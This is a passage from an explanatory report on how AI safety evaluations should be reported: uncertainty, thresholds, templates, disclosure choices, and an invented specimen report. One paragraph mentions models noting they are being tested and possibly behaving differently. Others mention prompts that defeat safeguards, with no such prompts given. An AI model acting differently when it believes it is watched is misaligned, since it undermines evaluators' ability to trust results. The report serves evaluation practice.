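| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Confidence intervals or standard errors | Care with internet access; safeguards against cheating | Document the settings of the test |
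| NAAIMES guidance | Standard errors or intervals; several trials per item | Consider the risk when choosing a test; keep items private; turn off the internet if the task doesn't need it | Model version, provider, prompts, settings, code version and full logs |
| STREAM | A measure of uncertainty and the number of runs | Not in the checklist | Exact model version, active safeguards and elicitation |
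| EU Code, Appendix 3 | Part of internal validity | Part of internal validity | Needed for reproducibility |
| ISED | Confidence intervals in almost all reports | Keep part of the test set private | Enough detail to repeat the test or relate it to one's own use |

The advice from NIST, NAAIMES, ISED and STREAM is voluntary. The EU Code is also voluntary, but companies that sign it commit to its requirements and can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. These duties don't apply to an independent researcher who tests someone else's model. Developers that don't sign the Code have to show compliance in some other way. Those that sign send their full safety reports to the EU's AI Office, so the public may see much less than the regulator does.

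### Deciding what a score will mean

A reader of a safety test needs to know which scores would have worried the developer. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which results would show that a model has a dangerous ability, which would show that it lacks one, and whether they chose these thresholds before the test. NAAIMES considers it best practice for evaluators to also agree on the experiments and a draft of the report before they start working with the model. Agreeing on these in advance makes it harder to explain away an inconvenient result.

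The thresholds have to allow for chance. In one of STREAM's model answers, a score below 60% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting is strong evidence that a model lacks expert ability. Suppose the test has 48 questions, as in another of STREAM's examples. A model that gets 24 right scores 50%, below the threshold, but its 95% interval runs from 36% to 64%, so the developer can't rule out a true score of 60%. The whole interval is below 60% only if the model gets 22 or fewer questions right. A report should state whether the threshold applies to the score or to the upper end of the interval. For ruling out a danger, it should apply to the upper end.

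Intervals are also easy to misuse when comparing models. ISED says that if two models get 83 and 87 of 100 questions right, there may be no reason to think the second is better, because their intervals overlap. The conclusion is right, since a lead of four questions could easily be chance, but a report should base it on the paired interval for the difference between the two scores, not on overlap.

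### Forms and templates

A standard lists what to report, while a documentation format also fixes the layout, so readers can find the same facts in every report. Without a common format, a reader comparing two scores may have to search a leaderboard, a company announcement and a benchmark paper, and each may leave out something different.

Reporting formats differ mainly in what they describe. A model card gives a model's basic details and test results, but even a complete one can leave out how the tests were run. Audit Cards, which McCaslin and colleagues discuss among earlier proposals, describe the conditions of an evaluation, such as the evaluators' computing resources, their access to data and who reviewed their work. STREAM's three-page template covers a test's design, set-up and results, and what the results mean for risk.

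*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a NIST draft from July, provides templates for describing models and datasets. NIST intends to submit a final version to the US committee that works on international AI standards. Using the templates is voluntary, but a company must meet the draft's "shall" requirements to claim that it follows one.

The model template covers a model's design and parameters (the numbers it learned in training), but not the software around it, such as filters that block harmful answers. Amironesei and Dunietz leave whole systems for later because they consider documentation practices for systems less mature. This is a large omission for an evaluation report, since safeguards and scaffolds can greatly change a score. A developer who uses the template should add a record of the set-up like the one for Heron 2.1.

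McCaslin and colleagues require all the information to be in one document. If the benchmark's original paper gives human scores but the developer's report omits them, the report gets no credit for them. Developers therefore have to copy some facts, but they also have to check that those facts still apply. For example, OpenAI's o3 report used ProtocolQA, a biology benchmark whose questions OpenAI had changed from multiple-choice to open-ended. Human scores on the multiple-choice version would be too high for a fair comparison, because people could pick the right answer from a list.

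### What developers disclose

Leading AI companies usually publish their test results in a system card or model card when they release a model. According to McCaslin and colleagues, these documents are inconsistent and often omit basic details about the tests. Some compare a model with the "average human" without saying how expert the humans were. Some give results only for a model with its safeguards on, which may make it look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them.

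OpenAI has said it will publish the scope of its tests, its evaluations for each category of risk and its reasons for releasing a model. Anthropic has promised to publish key information about evaluation and deployment, except for sensitive details. The passages that McCaslin and colleagues quote from these policies don't cover error bars, contamination checks or prompts, so a company could keep its promise and still publish a score that readers can't interpret.

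Bean and colleagues found similar gaps in research papers, as did Gringras and Salahshoor. System cards may differ, because large developers have more staff to write them but also more reason to be selective.

A developer can disclose more about one score than another, even for the same model. For o3-mini's score on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI disclosed how many tasks it had left out and why. If STREAM covered coding tests, this would earn full credit for reporting the number of items. But OpenAI didn't say which problems it used for o3-mini's FrontierMath score. One more sentence could have ruled out one possible reason why Epoch AI's result was so different.

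Meta's report on Muse Spark is a better example. Meta published how often the model's output mentioned that it was being tested and whether this seemed to affect its behaviour, as NAAIMES later asked all evaluators to do. This made the report less flattering but much more useful, because readers could see which results to doubt.

### What to keep back

ISED recommends being as open as possible by default, except about dangerous information, ways to get round safeguards, and test items that would lose their value if they leaked. It also distinguishes between the public, the model's developer, and trusted bodies such as government institutes. The table below applies these distinctions to the kinds of information in a typical report.

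| Information | Public | Trusted reviewer | Model's developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, intervals, number of items and set-up | All | All | All |
| Private test items | A random sample, or a few written for the report | All | None, apart from what its servers have to receive |
| Questions and answers about weapons | A redacted example, and how experts checked the set | All, under secure conditions | What it needs to fix a fault |
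| Prompts that defeat the safeguards | That they exist, and roughly how much work they took | All | All |

Evaluators should give the developer the prompts that defeat its safeguards, so that it can fix the weakness, but withhold private test items, because the developer could train on them, deliberately or by accident. If a private test item defeats a safeguard, the evaluator can write new examples of the same weakness and send those instead.

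A redacted question can still be informative. One example in STREAM asks for a way to alter a pathogen. McCaslin and colleagues remove the names of the pathogen and the trait involved, but keep the four things a good answer must include. They replace the dangerous parts of the answer with their approximate length, and note that the question is harder than 54% of those in the test. Readers learn what kind of question it is and how much detail it demands, but nothing that would help make a weapon.

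DualChem, Scale AI's secret chemistry test, shows how much a test's owner can disclose without publishing the questions. FedScoop reports the subjects the questions cover and the number of models tested (about 30). It also reports that experts wrote the questions and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Publishing an interval of about 63% to 71% around the top score would reveal nothing about chemistry. Neither would publishing the number of trials, the model version or the number of refusals, so secrecy is a poor reason to leave them out.

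It is harder to release transcripts while keeping a test private, because a transcript contains the question. Researchers at Princeton consider transcripts essential for checking how an agent behaved. An evaluator can publish the transcripts from public questions and let a trusted reviewer read those from private questions. The reviewer can then report whether the agent behaved differently on the two sets.

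STREAM relies on the same kind of reviewer. A developer can leave out a sensitive detail without losing credit if it says it showed the detail to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party provides a statement about it. The statement needs to be specific, because "We reviewed the evaluation" might mean that someone only read a summary. A useful statement would be: "We read all 600 questions and the transcripts of 50 runs chosen at random. The report describes them accurately. We did not rerun the test, and the developer did not pay us."

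ISED also wants evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer. An evaluator that depends on a developer for business may do honest work, but readers can take the conflict into account only if they know about it. FrontierMath's contributors and readers couldn't do so while the contract kept OpenAI's funding secret.

According to ISED, how much of a test to keep private is still an open question. ISED argues that withholding a small part does little to prevent contamination, because developers can use the published items to generate similar training data. A larger private part also gives a more precise score.

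### Cost, secrecy and form-filling

AI companies release models quickly, and Amironesei and Dunietz acknowledge that documentation requires money and staff and can delay a release. They add that it can also save time later, because teams can find out what their colleagues did without asking them. The net effect will differ between companies, but writing down settings during a test takes much less time than reconstructing them afterwards.

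McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers and found that many of STREAM's criteria could be met in only a few sentences. A full report can still be long. Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic graders, so a typical test with a model as grader and a human comparison has to meet 18. The report as a whole has to meet another five. A report on ten such tests therefore needs 185 answers, or perhaps 7,000 to 11,000 words at two or three sentences each.

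A large developer can afford to do this for tests that decide whether a model is safe to release, but a university group testing a model on school mathematics shouldn't have to. ISED suggests matching the amount of disclosure to the possible harm. NAAIMES says it is still an open question what evaluators with little money should do first. They could sensibly start with the number of questions, the interval, the exact model version, the prompt and the number of refusals, which cost almost nothing to report because the evaluator already has them. Checking a model grader against people, or recruiting experts for a human comparison, can cost more than the rest of the test.

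Developers have a stronger reason to withhold results that could themselves help someone do harm. Amironesei and Dunietz point out that test results that help a customer choose a suitable model can also help a criminal choose one. In that case, a developer might publish only whether the score passed a threshold and give the score itself to a reviewer. Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason for withholding details. A company may not want to publish a scaffold that took a year to build, but it can still disclose that it used an internal scaffold, which tools the scaffold has, how many tokens it used and whether customers can get it.

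Critics can also object that companies will fill in the form without improving the test, because STREAM measures only the quality of the reporting. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report on a badly flawed evaluation could meet the standard. They tried to discourage empty answers by asking specific questions, such as what experience the question writers had, instead of asking how the developer built the test. Five people also used a late draft of the standard to grade two recent reports, and the researchers then clarified the criteria to make the grades more consistent.

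Specific questions help, but a total score can hide a serious omission. If a report is graded on 23 equally weighted criteria, it loses one point, or about 4% of the total, for leaving out every measure of uncertainty, and the same for omitting the time allowed for studying the results. Reviewers should therefore publish the grade for each criterion, and readers should look at the ones that matter for their decision.

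McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulation of diesel emissions tests as a warning of what can happen when companies control the evidence about their own products. A more detailed reporting form would not have stopped Volkswagen, because the company was willing to cheat. Independent researchers exposed the problem by measuring emissions on the road. The most valuable parts of an evaluation report are therefore those that let somebody else repeat the test or check the answers, because they make exaggeration riskier.

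### A specimen report

The report below describes how an invented model, Kestrel 3, did on an invented test, ClauseCheck. In each item, the model reads a contract and names the one clause that contradicts the rest. An outside evaluator wrote the report. Readers in a hurry can start with the lines marked ►.

| | Line | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| ► | Claim | Kestrel 3 finds the faulty clause in about 72% of contracts like those in the test. We did not test whether it can review a contract with several faults or none |
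| ► | Private score | 72.0% (432 of 600 items); 95% interval 68.3% to 75.4% |
| | Public score | 76.0% (456 of 600 items); 95% interval 72.4% to 79.2% |
| ► | Public-private gap | 4.0 points; 95% interval −1.0 to 9.0. We split one pool of items at random. We had about an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 7 points |
| | Change from Kestrel 2 | +3.0 points on the same private items; paired 95% interval −0.7 to +6.7, so chance could explain it |
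| | Search for leaks | The developer reports that no public item shares 13 consecutive words with its training data. This search misses most rewordings |
| | Access to private items | Two writers, three checkers and one outside reviewer. The developer's servers received the questions during the test, but not the answers. It agreed to delete them within 30 days, which we can't verify |
| ► | Model | `kestrel-3-2026-10-20`, the version that customers get, through the developer's own interface; tested 9 to 11 November 2026 |
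| ► | Attempts | One per item |
| | Settings | High reasoning effort, average of 6,200 tokens per item; temperature 1.0 (provider default); full prompt in the appendix |
| | Tools and safeguards | No scaffold, tools or internet access; safeguards on, as for customers |
| | Tuning | Six prompts tried on 60 other items in eight hours; no gain from the last three |
| ► | Refusals and errors | On the private items, 3 refusals and 5 server errors after three retries each, all scored as wrong. Eight correct answers instead would have given 73.3% |
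| | Grading | A program compares the clause number with the answer key. Independent lawyers checked the key for 100 random private items and found 2 errors |
| | Independence of items | Each item uses a different contract, and no two contracts come from the same template |
| ► | Interests | The developer paid for the test but could not change the report or prevent its publication |
| | Withheld | Private items and their transcripts. The outside reviewer read all 600 items and confirms that this report describes them accurately |
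| | Published | Public items with the result for each, their transcripts, and the evaluation code at commit `3be81d0` |

A law firm that wants a model with at least 70% accuracy can't be sure that Kestrel 3 qualifies, because the interval for its private score starts at 68.3%. An advertisement might have given only the public score of 76%, whose whole interval is above 70%. The four-point gap between the scores may be luck, or the model may have memorized about 14% of the public items. The firm should use the private score, and if its own contracts are longer or more complicated than those in the test, it should try the model on some of them before buying.
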